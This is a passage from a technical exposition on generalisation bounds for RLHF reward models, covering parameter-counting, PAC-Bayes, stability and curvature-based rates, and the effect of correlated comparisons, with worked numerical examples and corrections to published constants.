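Finally, the reward class must not depend on the data. A developer who tries ten caps and keeps the one that works best can repair the guarantee by giving each cap a failure probability of δ/10. At 10,000 comparisons and B = 3, this raises the deviation term only from 0.16 to 0.21. Features already fitted to the same data are harder to correct for. A linear head on a language model that has learned to imitate the chosen responses, like the one Verhoeven and colleagues used, would look like a small, fixed class, but its features would already contain information about the labels. A public preference dataset could also have been part of a language model's original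 training data. In both cases the theorem would understate the possible gap.

### Networks with billions of parameters

Computers store weights with finite precision, so even a large neural network belongs to a finite class. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion weights. If each is stored in 16 bits, the class contains at most 2^(96 billion) models, and log M is about 67 billion. For B = 3 and a million comparisons, the union bound on the gap is about 1,100 nats. The cap on scores already limits the gap to 6 nats, so the bound is vacuous, meaning that it adds nothing to what we knew without data. Reducing the bound to 0.1 nats would require about 120 trillion comparisons.

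Training fewer weights does not help much. *OR Else* trained only about a million weights on 8,000 comparisons, and the same calculation gives a bound of 158.

More careful ways of measuring the size of the network run into similar trouble. Luo and colleagues study fully connected networks and prove a bound on the largest gap. Apart from constants and logarithms, it grows with the square root of

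(number of possible responses × number of layers × number of weights)/n.

For a language model, the number of possible responses alone makes this enormous. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different 100-token responses.

The theorem on errors in the scores lets the network grow with the data. If the true reward has smoothness β and the input has d dimensions, the leading term in the squared error shrinks as n^(−β/(d + 2β)), up to logarithmic factors. With β = 2, halving that term takes 128 times as much data when d = 10, and 2^2,050 times as much when d = 4,096, a plausible size for a hidden state. Rewards that depend on only a few directions in the input would be easier to learn, but the theorem does not assume such structure.

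The paper's simulation suggests that network size matters less than these bounds imply. The researchers trained networks with between 64 and about 20 million weights on 16,384 comparisons with ten-dimensional inputs. Regret fell and then rose as the networks grew, but a broad range of architectures came close to the minimum. With 16-bit weights, the counting bound is vacuous above about 3,000 weights, so it could not have been used to predict where regret would start to rise.

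If a network can fit every possible set of labels with score differences of 6, its complexity is 6 and the theorem's bound exceeds 24. No sharper inequality can fix this, because the class contains models that memorise the dataset and fail elsewhere. A useful bound has to distinguish the model that training returned from the worst one it could have returned.

A held-out set of 10,000 comparisons certifies the true risk of a six-billion-parameter model to within 0.08, without any theory of training. However, it cannot show in advance how many training comparisons will be enough, or how far the model is from r°. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to explain why large models generalise.

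### Bounds that take account of the trained model

As in the linear bound, one can measure the size of the weights instead of counting parameters. If training leaves the weights close to their starting values, the relevant class may be much smaller than the full network's. But norm-based bounds for deep networks usually multiply together a measure of how much each layer can stretch its input. If each of 32 layers can double it, the product is over four billion. So Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, dismiss most classical bounds as too loose to be practical for deep networks.

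Another approach gives the models unequal shares of the failure probability. Before seeing the data, assign each model r a prior weight P(r), with all the weights adding up to 1. In the union bound, allow model r a failure probability of δP(r) instead of δ/M. Every model then satisfies

|L(r) − L̂(r)| ≤ B √(2[log(1/P(r)) + log(2/δ)]/n).

The bound is now small for models with high prior probability, however many others are in the class. A natural prior gives higher probability to models with shorter descriptions. If a suitable code describes the model in K bits, we can set P(r) = 2^(−K), and log(1/P(r)) becomes 0.693K, so models that can be described in fewer bits have a smaller bound.

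PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea to a reward model whose weights are drawn at random from a distribution Q. They replace log(1/P(r)) with the KL divergence from the prior to Q, and usually add a small logarithmic term. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that these bounds place no restriction on how training finds the model. It also observes that only the change from the pretrained weights needs a short description, because those weights were fixed beforehand.

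With B = 3 and a million comparisons, guaranteeing a gap below 0.1 requires a description shorter than 800 bits, or about 100 bytes. With 100,000 comparisons, the limit is 75 bits. Training can change billions of weights, so nearly all of those changes would have to be redundant for the description to be this short.

Informative bounds of this kind exist for language models. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) reports what it describes as the first, for models with up to about 800 million parameters. Larger models were easier to compress and had better bounds, although counting parameters would predict worse ones. But *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) reports that the compressed models behind those bounds wrote ungrammatical text, which it attributes to the small number of independent documents. It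 shows that counting individual tokens as data points instead gives informative bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters.

This technique is hard to apply to reward models because a comparison provides only one label, however long the responses are, while a document provides a prediction target at every token. The 2026 paper on verifiable rewards extends compression bounds to post-training, but it studies language models whose answers a program can check.

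*VRM* (2026) comes closer, with a PAC-Bayes theorem that bounds the share of comparisons misranked by a reward model trained on human preferences. As we saw, a low misranking rate can go with a high cross-entropy loss, so the theorem does not bound L(r̂). *VRM* also argues that using hidden variables gives a tighter bound than an ordinary reward model would have. Even if it does, a tighter upper bound doesn't prove that the actual error is smaller.

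*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) applies PAC-Bayes to the policy rather than the reward model. It takes a reward model as given and bounds the difference between the policy's measured and expected performance over prompts and sampled responses. The reward model's errors appear as a separate term, which has to be bounded by another result.

### Stability

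A training procedure is stable if replacing one example in the dataset barely changes the result. Stability limits overfitting because a model that memorises a comparison must change noticeably when that comparison is replaced.

A simple example is a linear head trained with a penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of w. The penalty gives the training objective a minimum curvature of λ, and replacing one comparison changes the objective's slope by at most 2V/n. The replacement therefore moves the weights by at most 2V/(λn) and changes the loss on any comparison by at most 2V²/(λn). The average generalisation gap is also at most 2V²/(λn), which is 0.02 for V = 1, λ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, even though score differences can still exceed 10 under this penalty. However, a large penalty adds bias, and the argument doesn't carry over directly to training a whole network because the loss is then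 not convex in the weights.

In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) use stability to study the policy. They criticise earlier work for focusing on how accurately the reward model recovers its true weights, which requires data that cover all the relevant features. Their weaker coverage assumption is that the part of any response's features not covered by the training prompts shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. They prove that the policy's shortfall from the best possible value of the KL-penalised objective is of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. Simulations with 24 and 32 features matched this rate.

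In their theory, n is the number of prompts used in reinforcement learning, and the true reward of every response is available and linear in known features. Under a stronger coverage assumption, a finite number of prompts is enough to recover the true weights exactly with high probability. Exact recovery would be impossible with noisy comparisons, because their random labels always leave some error in the estimated weights. The result may help explain why a policy generalises to new prompts, but it doesn't bound the gap between a reward model's empirical and true risk.

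### Which responses are linked

The theory of Qiu and colleagues replaces the size of the reward class with a graph of how information spreads between responses. Each response is a node, and edges link responses that were compared or that the pretrained network treats as similar. They estimate the difference in reward between two responses by following a path between them, and the variance that accumulates along the path measures the uncertainty.

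They use this graph to compare two ways of generating responses. In the usual method, each response is generated independently. In theirs, responses to the same prompt branch from shared beginnings, like a tree. For very diverse tasks where similarity is only a rough guide to reward, they predict that the tree reduces uncertainty by a factor of up to order log n/log log n. If similarity is a very reliable guide on such tasks, independent responses do better. For less diverse tasks, the two methods perform equally well up to a constant factor.

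In experiments on dialogue, mathematics and summarisation, the researchers trained reward models on about 20,000 pairs per task, labelled by GPT-4 instead of humans. Policies trained with the tree-based reward models beat those trained with the usual ones in 65% of comparisons on average, from 58% for summarisation to 74% for dialogue. GPT-4 also judged these comparisons, so the result partly measures how well each policy learned GPT-4's preferences.

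The theory assumes that the trained reward model makes nearly optimal use of all the information in the graph, which rules out the kind of overfitting that the standard theorem is meant to control. The results also leave out constant factors, so they cannot give a numerical bound for a particular dataset. They are more useful for deciding which responses to generate than for certifying a reward model.

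### Graded labels

Developers can also reduce the complexity by asking labellers for more than a binary choice. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, note that the Llama team recorded four levels of preference strength. But when it trained Llama 3, the team treated the top two levels as equivalent and discarded the comparisons at the other two.

The paper proposes turning such grades into a numeric label Z, which might be 1 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better", 0.5 for a tie, and so on. The loss is the same cross-entropy that the 2017 work on video clips used for ties, with Z as the weight on the first response.

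The main assumption is that the average of Z over labellers equals p, the share who prefer the first response. Since the loss is linear in Z, every reward model then has the same true risk with graded labels as with binary ones.

Liu and colleagues prove that the Rademacher complexity of the losses is no larger with graded labels than with binary ones. Tossing a coin that comes up 1 with probability Z turns a graded label Z into a binary one. The graded loss is the average of the binary loss over these tosses, and the maximum of an average is at most the average of the maximum, as in the symmetrisation argument. Labels equal to p would give the lowest complexity.

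The theorem doesn't give the size of the reduction, which is zero if labellers use only the extreme grades. But if p lies between 0.25 and 0.75 for every pair and all labels are either 0.25 or 0.75, the slope of the loss is never steeper than 0.75. This reduces the complexity term by a quarter, and the range of the loss falls from 6 to 3.94. For linear scores and 10,000 comparisons, the bound then drops from 0.40 to 0.29.

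The improvement depends on labellers using the grades as intended. The paper suggests telling them that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. That is difficult to judge, and the two companies that labelled HelpSteer3 gave strong and hedged verdicts in quite different proportions. If labellers use "slightly better" when 90% of people would agree with them, the fitted score differences will be too small, as they are with softened labels.

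In the paper's experiments, finer labels improved accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same dataset and on a separate benchmark. The researchers trained reward models with one and two billion parameters on labels generated from the scores of a 27-billion-parameter reward model. The results therefore support the statistical argument but don't test whether people can provide unbiased grades.

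## Tighter bounds from the curvature of the loss

The standard theorem's bound on excess risk halves when the number of comparisons quadruples, but the excess risk itself often halves when the number doubles. The theorem allows for the largest gap between empirical and true risk anywhere in the reward class, while training is mostly a choice among models close to the best one. The empirical risks of these models have nearly the same error, so most of it cancels in the difference between their empirical risks.

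### Why the errors cancel

Suppose 1,000 labellers judge one pair, and each prefers the better response with probability 0.731, so the true score difference is 1. The average loss of the correct model on these labels has a standard error of 0.014. The fitted score difference has a standard error of 0.071, and a model with an error of that size has an excess risk of only 0.0005.

The excess risk is so small because the expected loss is flat at its minimum. If Δ is the error in the score difference, then for small errors

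excess risk ≈ ½ p(1 − p) Δ².

The factor p(1 − p) is the curvature of the loss, meaning its second derivative with respect to the score difference. It is 0.25 at p = 50%, 0.197 at p = 73.1% and 0.0025 at p = 99.75%.

To extend this to a whole class, suppose that all scores lie between −B and B, and let γ be the smallest curvature that this allows. Let s² be the average of Δ² over the distribution of pairs, where Δ is now the disagreement between a model r and the best model r°. Suppose for the moment that the class is convex, which means that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Moving from r° towards r then stays inside the class, so it cannot lower the true risk at first, and the curvature makes the risk rise from there:

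L(r) − L(r°) ≥ (γ/2) s².

The loss never changes faster than the score difference, so the losses of r and r° on one comparison differ by an amount with a standard deviation of at most s. Averaged over n independent comparisons, this becomes s/√n. Training prefers r̂ to r° only if chance favours r̂ by at least its excess risk, so the excess risk is at most c·s/√n, where c is a multiple that depends on the size of the class. Substituting the bound on s gives

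L(r̂) − L(r°) ≤ 2c²/(γn).

This is only a sketch, because a full proof has to control c for all models at once. The rate is faster because a smaller excess risk implies a smaller disagreement, which reduces the effect of chance.

The same cancellation reduces noise when developers compare two reward models on the same held-out set. With 10,000 comparisons and a 73.1% preference for one response, each average loss has a standard error of about 0.004. If the two models' score differences are 0.3 apart, the difference between their losses has a standard error of 0.0013.

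The curvature inequality can fail when the class of reward models is not convex. Suppose a class contains only two models, one that scores a response 1 higher than the alternative and one that scores it 1 lower, and 50.5% of labellers prefer that response. The second model has an excess risk of 0.01. With 10,000 labels, it still has the lower training loss about 16% of the time, because the two models are far apart and the sampling errors in their losses do not cancel. When preferences are this close to even, the excess risk can shrink only like 1/√n. Neural networks also form a non-convex class, but if the class contains r*, the inequality holds without convexity because r* minimises the expected loss on every pair.

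### A finite class that contains the true reward

For a finite class of M models that includes r*, there is a short proof that needs no cap on the scores. It measures the distance between the true probability p and the model's prediction q by the squared Hellinger distance,

h² = (√p − √q)² + (√(1 − p) − √(1 − q))².

Take any model r. For each comparison, divide the probability that r gave to the labeller's choice by the true probability of that choice, and take the square root. The expectation of this quantity on one pair is

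√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)) = 1 − h²/2.

Multiply the square roots for all n comparisons together. Because the comparisons are independent, the expected product is (1 − E[h²]/2)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−nE[h²]/2). A model matches or beats r* on the training loss only if the product is at least 1, and Markov's inequality limits the probability of that to exp(−nE[h²]/2). Adding up these probabilities over the class shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the empirical minimiser satisfies

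E[h²] ≤ 2 log(M/δ)/n.

For a million candidates, 10,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the bound on E[h²] is 0.0034. A standard inequality bounds the excess risk by (2 + 2B)E[h²] when scores lie between −B and B. With B = 3, the excess risk is at most 0.027, compared with 0.26 from the standard argument.

Even with this improvement, bounds that count a large network's parameters are too loose to be useful. For six billion weights stored in 16 bits each, guaranteeing an excess risk below 0.1 nats would take about 11 trillion comparisons.

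### The error of a linear reward model

Zhu and colleagues prove a fast rate for a linear head on fixed features, assuming that the Bradley–Terry model holds and the true reward is linear in those features. Let d now stand for the number of features, w* for the true weights and ŵ for the fitted ones. For comparison i, let vᵢ be the features of one response minus those of the other. The lemma bounds

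s² = (1/n) Σᵢ ((ŵ − w*) · vᵢ)²,

which is the mean squared error in the score differences of the compared pairs. In matrix form, with S = (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢvᵢᵀ, it is the squared length of ŵ − w* in a norm weighted by the data.

The proof starts with the curvature. Let g be the slope of the empirical risk at w*. Since every pair has curvature of at least γ,

L̂(ŵ) − L̂(w*) ≥ g · (ŵ − w*) + (γ/2) s².

The left-hand side is at most zero because ŵ minimises the empirical risk. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |g · (ŵ − w*)| is at most s times √(gᵀS⁻¹g). Combining the two gives

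s ≤ (2/γ) √(gᵀS⁻¹g).

It remains to bound the noise in g. The slope at w* is an average of the vectors vᵢ, each multiplied by the difference between the predicted probability and the actual label. These differences have mean zero and variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is at most ¼. The expectation of gᵀS⁻¹g is therefore at most

(1/(4n²)) Σᵢ vᵢᵀS⁻¹vᵢ = d/(4n),

since the sum equals nd. It follows that the average of s² is at most d/(γ²n), so the typical error is of order √(d/n). Zhu and colleagues prove a version that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, in which d + log(1/δ) replaces d and an unspecified constant multiplies the bound. Their curvature inequality omits the factor of ½, but that constant can absorb it.

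If the comparisons leave some combination of features untested, S has no inverse. The lemma therefore adds a small multiple λ of the identity matrix to S, which introduces a term of order λ times the squared cap on the weights into the bound.

### The constant γ

The lemma as printed uses the wrong range for γ. If every score lies between −B and B, a score difference can be as large as 2B, but the printed formula evaluates the curvature at B:

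printed: γ = 1/(2 + e^(−B) + e^B)

correct: γ = 1/(2 + e^(−2B) + e^(2B)).

The paper's proof derives the version with 2B, which also appears in its theorems for rankings split into pairs and for nonlinear rewards. The mistake is probably a slip in the statement, but it greatly affects any number calculated from it.

| Cap B | γ as printed | γ from the proof | Increase in comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
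| 1 | 0.197 | 0.105 | 3.5 times |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.018 | 35 times |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.0025 | 335 times |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.000045 | about 21,000 times |

With 4,096 features, 100,000 comparisons and B = 3, the bound d/(γ²n) gives a root-mean-square error of 4.5 points using the printed γ and 82 points using the correct γ. The 82-point bound is vacuous because two score differences between −6 and 6 cannot be more than 12 apart. Guaranteeing an error of 1 point would take about 670 million comparisons with the correct γ, compared with 2 million with the printed one.

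Luo and colleagues have a similar problem because they define their curvature constant over score differences only up to the largest reward, although differences can be twice as large. In their simulation, the largest reward is 2, but the rewards of the two responses can differ by 4. The curvature is 0.105 at a difference of 2 and 0.018 at 4.

Even the correct γ is set by the most lopsided preference that the cap allows. If most pairs have true differences near 1, the loss has about 80 times more curvature at those pairs than at a difference of 6, and the actual error will be far smaller than the bound.

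### The large-sample result

As n grows with d fixed, the worst-case constant disappears. Zhu and colleagues give the classical result that the fitted weights approach a normal distribution around w*, with a variance equal to the inverse of the information in the data. (Their printed formula for the information omits a factor of one half that their appendix includes. For pairs, the printed version would wrongly halve the variance.)

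Let H be the average of p(1 − p)vvᵀ over the distribution of pairs. It gives the curvature of the true risk at w*, so

L(ŵ) − L(w*) ≈ ½ (ŵ − w*)ᵀ H (ŵ − w*).

The noise in the slope g also has variance H/n, because the variance of a label is p(1 − p). Pairs with little curvature therefore have equally little noise. The fitted weights differ from w* by approximately −H⁻¹g, so their variance is H⁻¹/n. Substituting this gives a mean excess risk of ½ · trace(HH⁻¹)/n, or

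mean excess risk ≈ d/(2n).

With 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons, the excess is 0.02 nats. The standard theorem's bound for linear scores was 0.13 at the same number of comparisons.

On average, fitting lowers the empirical risk by about d/(2n) from its value at w* and raises the true risk by about the same amount. The gap between the two is therefore about d/n, or 0.04 in this example. Akaike's information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between statistical models, uses the same correction.

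The earlier example of ten votes on one pair has d = 1 and n = 10, so the formula predicts an average training loss of 0.582 − 0.05 = 0.532, close to the exact figure of 0.527. But the mean excess risk was infinite, not the predicted 0.05, because all ten voters agree 4% of the time. The large-sample formula describes typical datasets, and without a cap or penalty it can fail to account for rare ones with very large excess risk.

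The formula also fails when n is not much larger than d. When n ≤ 2d, a linear head can fit every label at least half the time if the labels are coin tosses and the feature vectors are in general position. With 4,096 features, 2d is 8,192 comparisons. The formula gives an excess risk of 0.25 at n = 2d, although at least half of such datasets have no finite solution.

If the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, label noise may not match the curvature, and a ratio of the two replaces d. For the earlier model that scores answers by length alone, the ratio is 0.97 instead of 1, even though the model misranks two of the three answers. The ratio can be much larger when the best model in the class predicts a strong preference on pairs where labellers disagree.

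### How small the error can be

No method can do much better than order d/n when the reward has d free parameters. In the simplest case, a single pair has a true score difference of either 0 or 2/√n. After n labels, the divergence between the two label distributions is at most 0.5. By Pinsker's inequality, any method of guessing which difference is correct then fails at least a quarter of the time, averaged over the two cases. An estimate that was always within 1/√n of the truth would identify the correct difference, so every estimator must be off by 1/√n or more at least a quarter of the time, on the same average. With 10,000 labels, 1/√n is 0.01 points.

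If the n labels are divided equally among d unrelated pairs, each pair gets n/d labels, and the same argument gives a mean squared error of at least d/(4n). Zhu and colleagues state that their lemma has the best possible rate and cite a similar earlier argument by Shah and colleagues for items with separate scores.

The lemma's bound therefore has the right rate, but its dependence on γ is too pessimistic. By the Cramér–Rao inequality, an unbiased estimate of a score difference from m labels has a variance of at least 1/(m p(1 − p)). At a true difference of 6 this is 405/m, compared with 4/m for an evenly split pair. Lopsided pairs are harder to measure, but the minimum variance grows like 1/γ, while the lemma's bound grows like 1/γ². The extra factor of 1/γ comes from assuming the noisiest possible labels and the flattest possible loss at the same time, although no pair has both.

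### What changes for neural networks

A linear head on fixed features has a clear number of parameters. Zhu and colleagues also study rewards that are nonlinear in their parameters, but their bound for these rewards includes a term that does not shrink as n grows. They describe removing this term as an open problem.

Luo and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the network grow with the data. Their rate, which came up earlier, balances the largest gap in the class against the approximation error. Suppose the true reward has smoothness β, roughly the number of times it can be differentiated, and takes d numbers as input. If the network's depth is proportional to M, then up to constants and logarithms

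largest gap ≈ M/√n and approximation error ≈ M^(−2β/d).

The two errors are equal when M = n^(d/(2d + 4β)), and both are then n^(−β/(d + 2β)).

With β = 2 and d = 100, the exponent is −2/104, so doubling the data reduces this term by 1.3%. Halving the term would take 2⁵² (about 4.5 × 10¹⁵) times as many comparisons. The theorem also multiplies the term by (log n)², which rises by 12% when n goes from 100,000 to 200,000. The complete bound therefore increases by 11%, and it keeps increasing until n reaches about 10⁴⁵.

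The prescribed network is equally impractical. For 100 inputs and 100,000 comparisons, it is about a billion units wide and more than half a million layers deep. The theorem shows that a suitably growing network eventually learns the reward, but it is no practical help in deciding how many comparisons to collect.

The proof also uses curvature only to convert the bound on excess risk into an error in the scores. Using it to derive that bound would reduce both errors. The largest gap could in principle shrink to order M²/n for the models that matter. The approximation error would shrink to M^(−4β/d), because an error in the scores near r* raises the true risk only by its square. Balancing the two gives n^(−2β/(d + 2β)), which doubles the exponent and matches the best possible worst-case rate for squared error in ordinary regression. The number of inputs, d, still matters more than curvature.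 For β = 2 and d = 100, doubling the data would cut the excess by only 2.6%, and halving the excess would take 67 million times as many comparisons.

Sun and colleagues obtain a rate of this faster kind. They study networks that take a fixed embedding of the prompt and response as input, and they measure the expected divergence from the true probabilities after capping the log ratio at some number T. Their bound is proportional to T, the depth of the network, (log n)² and

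φₙ = 2^(((1 + α)β + (3 + α)d)/((1 + α)β + d)) · n^(−(1 + α)β/((1 + α)β + d)).

The proof follows earlier work on classification, in which α measures how rarely the true probabilities come close to 0 or 1. The exponent of n matches that of the best rate for regression when α = 1, and is −β/(β + d) when α = 0.

Capping the log ratio avoids infinite divergences, but it also hides some serious errors. In the earlier example, a single misleading label put response C far above A, and the true risk could be infinite. With T = 10, that pair would add at most 0.01 to the truncated risk, because it makes up only about one in a thousand comparisons. A small truncated risk therefore doesn't guarantee a small L(r̂).

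The theorem also requires the training loss to be sufficiently close to its global minimum. In the most favourable case, with β = 2, d = 100 and n = 100,000, the product of φₙ and (log n)² is about 1,260 before it is multiplied by T, the depth and an unspecified constant. As with the bound of Luo and colleagues, the logarithms make the product grow at first as n increases, here until n is about 4 × 10²².

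### Measured learning curves

In principle, developers can estimate the rate by training on datasets of different sizes and measuring the held-out loss. If the excess risk shrinks like n^(−c), each doubling of the data improves the loss by 2^(−c) times as much as the previous doubling. Suppose the held-out losses at 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 comparisons are 0.620, 0.600 and 0.590. The improvement halves, so c = 1 and the loss approaches 0.580. If the last reading were 0.586 instead, c would be 0.51 and the limit would be 0.553. A difference of 0.004 in one reading, about one standard error for 10,000 held-out comparisons, greatly changes the estimates of both the rate and the limit.

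Published results usually report accuracy rather than loss. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that doubling the number of comparisons raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, in experiments with between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. If excess risk fell as 1/n, the first of the three doublings in that range would account for 57% of the total reduction and the last for 14%. About the same gain from each doubling would suggest a slower rate, but accuracy and loss need not improve together, so these results do not determine the exponent.

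More recent curves in the best-of-N paper by Pukdee and colleagues show that the rate also depends on how developers choose the pairs. They trained a linear head on frozen features from the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using labels from another reward model. Training on 2,048 pairs, each comparing the best of 16 responses with another from the same set, gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs from sets of two. The smaller dataset required generating twice as many responses (32,768 rather than 16,384), so which dataset is cheaper depends on the price of a label.

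In a simulation with a known reward, large sets gave better accuracy when there were few comparisons, but from 8,192 comparisons onwards, sets of two did as well or better. At 131,072 comparisons, they were up to 10 percentage points ahead of sets of eight. The real-data experiment showed no such reversal. The researchers suggest that their real test set did not weight all responses equally, so broad coverage may have mattered less.

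These curves do not test the d/(2n) formula, because the labelling model always picks the response it scores higher. The labels therefore have no Bradley–Terry noise, and the score differences that minimize the loss are infinite. The curves still show that the number of comparisons alone is not enough to predict accuracy, even for a linear head.

### From low excess risk to accurate scores

A low excess risk is useful for training a policy only if it implies accurate score differences. For a convex class, L(r) − L(r°) ≥ (γ/2) s², so the mean squared error s² in these differences is at most 2/γ times the excess risk. Pukdee and colleagues use convexity in a similar way to show that two similar distributions of comparisons have similar best reward models. The bound on s² does not require the Bradley–Terry model to hold, but if it does not hold, the bound only guarantees score differences close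 to those of r°, which may be wrong.

With an excess risk of 0.02 and B = 3, the inequality allows a root-mean-square error of 4.0 points. For pairs with a true difference near 1, the curvature is higher, so the typical error is about 0.45. With β = 0.1 in the KL penalty, even an error of 0.45 in a score difference changes the optimal policy's odds between the two responses by a factor of 90.

The conversion gets worse as preferences become more lopsided. The following table gives the range of score differences whose excess risk on a pair is at most 0.01.

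| True difference | Labellers who prefer the better response | Curvature | Score differences within 0.01 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | −0.28 to 0.28 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 1.59 to 2.46 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 3.09 to 5.28 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.0025 | 4.05 to 11.04 |

The ranges extend further upwards than downwards because the loss flattens as the model becomes more confident.

The Hellinger bound has the same weakness. Suppose the squared distance for one pair is at most 0.0034, the bound for a million candidates. If 73.1% of labellers prefer the better response, the fitted reward difference must lie between about 0.75 and 1.27. If 99.75% prefer it, the difference could even be infinite.

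Sun and colleagues convert their result in a similar way. A small Hellinger distance limits the error in the predicted probability, and dividing by p(1 − p) turns that into an error in the score difference. Their bound for the score difference is proportional to

(√p + √q)/(p̃(1 − p̃)),

where p̃ lies between the true and predicted probabilities. For a 99.75% preference, this factor is about 810 if p refers to the winning response but only about 40 if it refers to the losing one. Both versions are valid, since swapping the responses only reverses the sign of the score difference. The smaller factor grows like 1/√(p(1 − p)), in line with the Cramér–Rao inequality.

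Because of this factor, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses with fairly similar rewards. This is in tension with their proposal to compare responses to different prompts, which tends to widen the difference in reward. The better choice depends on what the reward model is for. One label on a 99.75% pair nearly always gives the right order but provides little information about the size of the difference. Labels on a closely matched pair provide more information about the size, but many are needed to establish the order.

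When labellers split evenly because two responses are equally good, their labels correctly train the reward model to give both the same score. Luo and colleagues nevertheless conclude from an experiment that developers may need to filter out ambiguous examples. They took between 10% and 80% of their training comparisons and replaced the preference probabilities with random values between 0.4 and 0.6. The more comparisons they changed, the worse the resulting choices became on a clean test set. But the new probabilities were unrelated to the true rewards, so the experiment shows the harm from wrong preferences rather than from close pairs.

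If the goal is only to order responses correctly, large true differences help, because a reward model misorders a pair only when its error is at least as large as the true difference. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a fraction s²/t² of pairs have errors larger than t. With s = 0.45, at most 5% of pairs have errors above 2 points, so nearly all pairs with true differences above 2 will be in the right order.

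Pukdee and colleagues use this reasoning to bound the accuracy of a reward model trained on best-of-N data, when the rejected response is an independent draw. Score differences in the best-fitting reward grow roughly in proportion to N, so the error term in their bound has N² in the denominator. However, the theorem assumes that the reward class has bounded scores and contains this best-fitting reward. A larger N therefore requires a larger cap B on the scores, and if the theorem's constant comes from the curvature, it grows like e^(2B). The bound supports their advice to use large N when labels are scarce, but it can't be used to find the best N.

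### Which scores the comparisons connect

All of these conversions apply to pairs like those in the dataset. To bound the error in individual scores, Luo and colleagues also need to know how well the comparisons connect the responses, which they measure with a connectivity constant. For a fixed set of responses, with the scores shifted so that their errors add up to zero, this constant is the smallest possible ratio of the mean squared error in the compared score differences to the total squared error in the scores. The guarantee on the scores weakens in proportion as the constant falls.

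InstructGPT's contractors ranked up to nine responses to a prompt, and nine responses form 36 pairs. If all 36 pairs are compared equally often, the constant is 0.25. If every comparison involves the same central response, it is 0.125. If the comparisons form a chain, in which each response is compared only with its neighbours, it is 0.015. For the same excess risk, the chain's guarantee is 17 times weaker than the guarantee from all 36 pairs, because small errors along the chain can add up.

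The constant can also shrink as the dataset grows, if one response is still compared only once, like C in the earlier example. In a four-response version by Luo and colleagues, the constant is about 4/(3n). Dividing an excess risk of order 1/n by a constant of the same order gives a guarantee on the scores that does not improve with more data.

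## Comparisons that are not independent

The bounds so far assume independent comparisons. Preference datasets rarely satisfy this, because collecting several judgements about one prompt is cheaper than using a new prompt for each judgement.

In each InstructGPT ranking of nine responses, every response appeared in eight of the 36 comparisons. Similar prompts also recurred. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI removed prompts that shared a long opening with another and accepted at most 200 from any one user, but 200 prompts from one person may still have a lot in common. Each contractor's tastes influenced thousands of comparisons. Some of the responses came from policies that OpenAI had trained with earlier comparisons, so earlier labels affected later pairs.

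### Effective sample size

For a reward model chosen in advance, the average loss is unbiased even if the comparisons are dependent, but it is less precise.

Suppose each of N prompts has m comparisons, so n = Nm. Let s² be the variance of the loss on one comparison, and let ρ be the correlation between the losses on two comparisons from the same prompt. The average loss on one prompt then has variance

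s²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m.

Averaging over N independent prompts divides this by N. The same variance would come from a smaller number of independent comparisons, the effective sample size:

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 5,000 prompts, 36 pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the denominator is 11.5, so the 180,000 pairs have an effective sample size of about 15,700. The standard error is 3.4 times what it would be if the pairs were independent. With only six pairs per prompt and the same correlation, 30,000 pairs would have an effective sample size of 12,000, so the other 150,000 pairs add only about 3,700. However many pairs each prompt has, the effective sample size stays below N/ρ, which is 16,667 here.

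Part of the correlation comes from ranking itself. The loss on a pair is a term that does not depend on the label, minus half the difference between the winner's score and the loser's. The total loss on a ranking therefore depends on the labels only through the number of comparisons each response wins minus the number it loses. If K responses are equally good and the labeller orders them at random, the variance of this total is (K + 1)/3 times what it would be if each pair were labelled independently. For nine responses the factor is 3.3, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.07. A correlation of 0.3 would need other causes, such as labellers misreading a prompt and getting most of the ranking wrong, or prompts differing greatly in difficulty.

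Developers can find the standard error without estimating ρ by averaging the losses within each prompt, calculating the standard deviation of those N averages, and dividing it by √N.

If the number of responses varies between prompts, pooling all the pairs gives a prompt with nine responses six times the weight of a prompt with four. This changes the true risk being estimated if, for example, contractors rank more responses to easy prompts. InstructGPT's loss function avoids the problem by dividing each prompt's total by its number of pairs.

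The same formula applies to labellers. If 40 people supply 4,500 comparisons each, a correlation of 0.01 between the losses on one person's comparisons makes the 180,000 comparisons equivalent to about 3,900 independent ones. This matters if the reward model has to predict the choices of other people. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", the InstructGPT paper, reports a test in which labellers were split into five groups and reward models were trained on four groups at a time. Accuracy was 72.4% for labellers in the training groups and 69.6% for those in the group left out.

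### Bounds for a whole class

The effective sample size describes the variance of one average for one reward model. The correlation can differ between models, so substituting 15,700 for n in the standard theorem would not give a valid bound for the whole class.

We can get a valid bound by treating each prompt, with all its comparisons, as a single block. If the prompts are independent, so are the blocks, and replacing one block changes the empirical risk by at most 2B/N. McDiarmid's inequality therefore holds with N in place of n. To bound the complexity term, we choose one comparison at random from each prompt. Each choice gives N independent comparisons, and the average loss over all the choices equals the average over the full dataset. Since the maximum of an average is at most the average of the maximum, the expected largest gap is no greater than for N independent comparisons.

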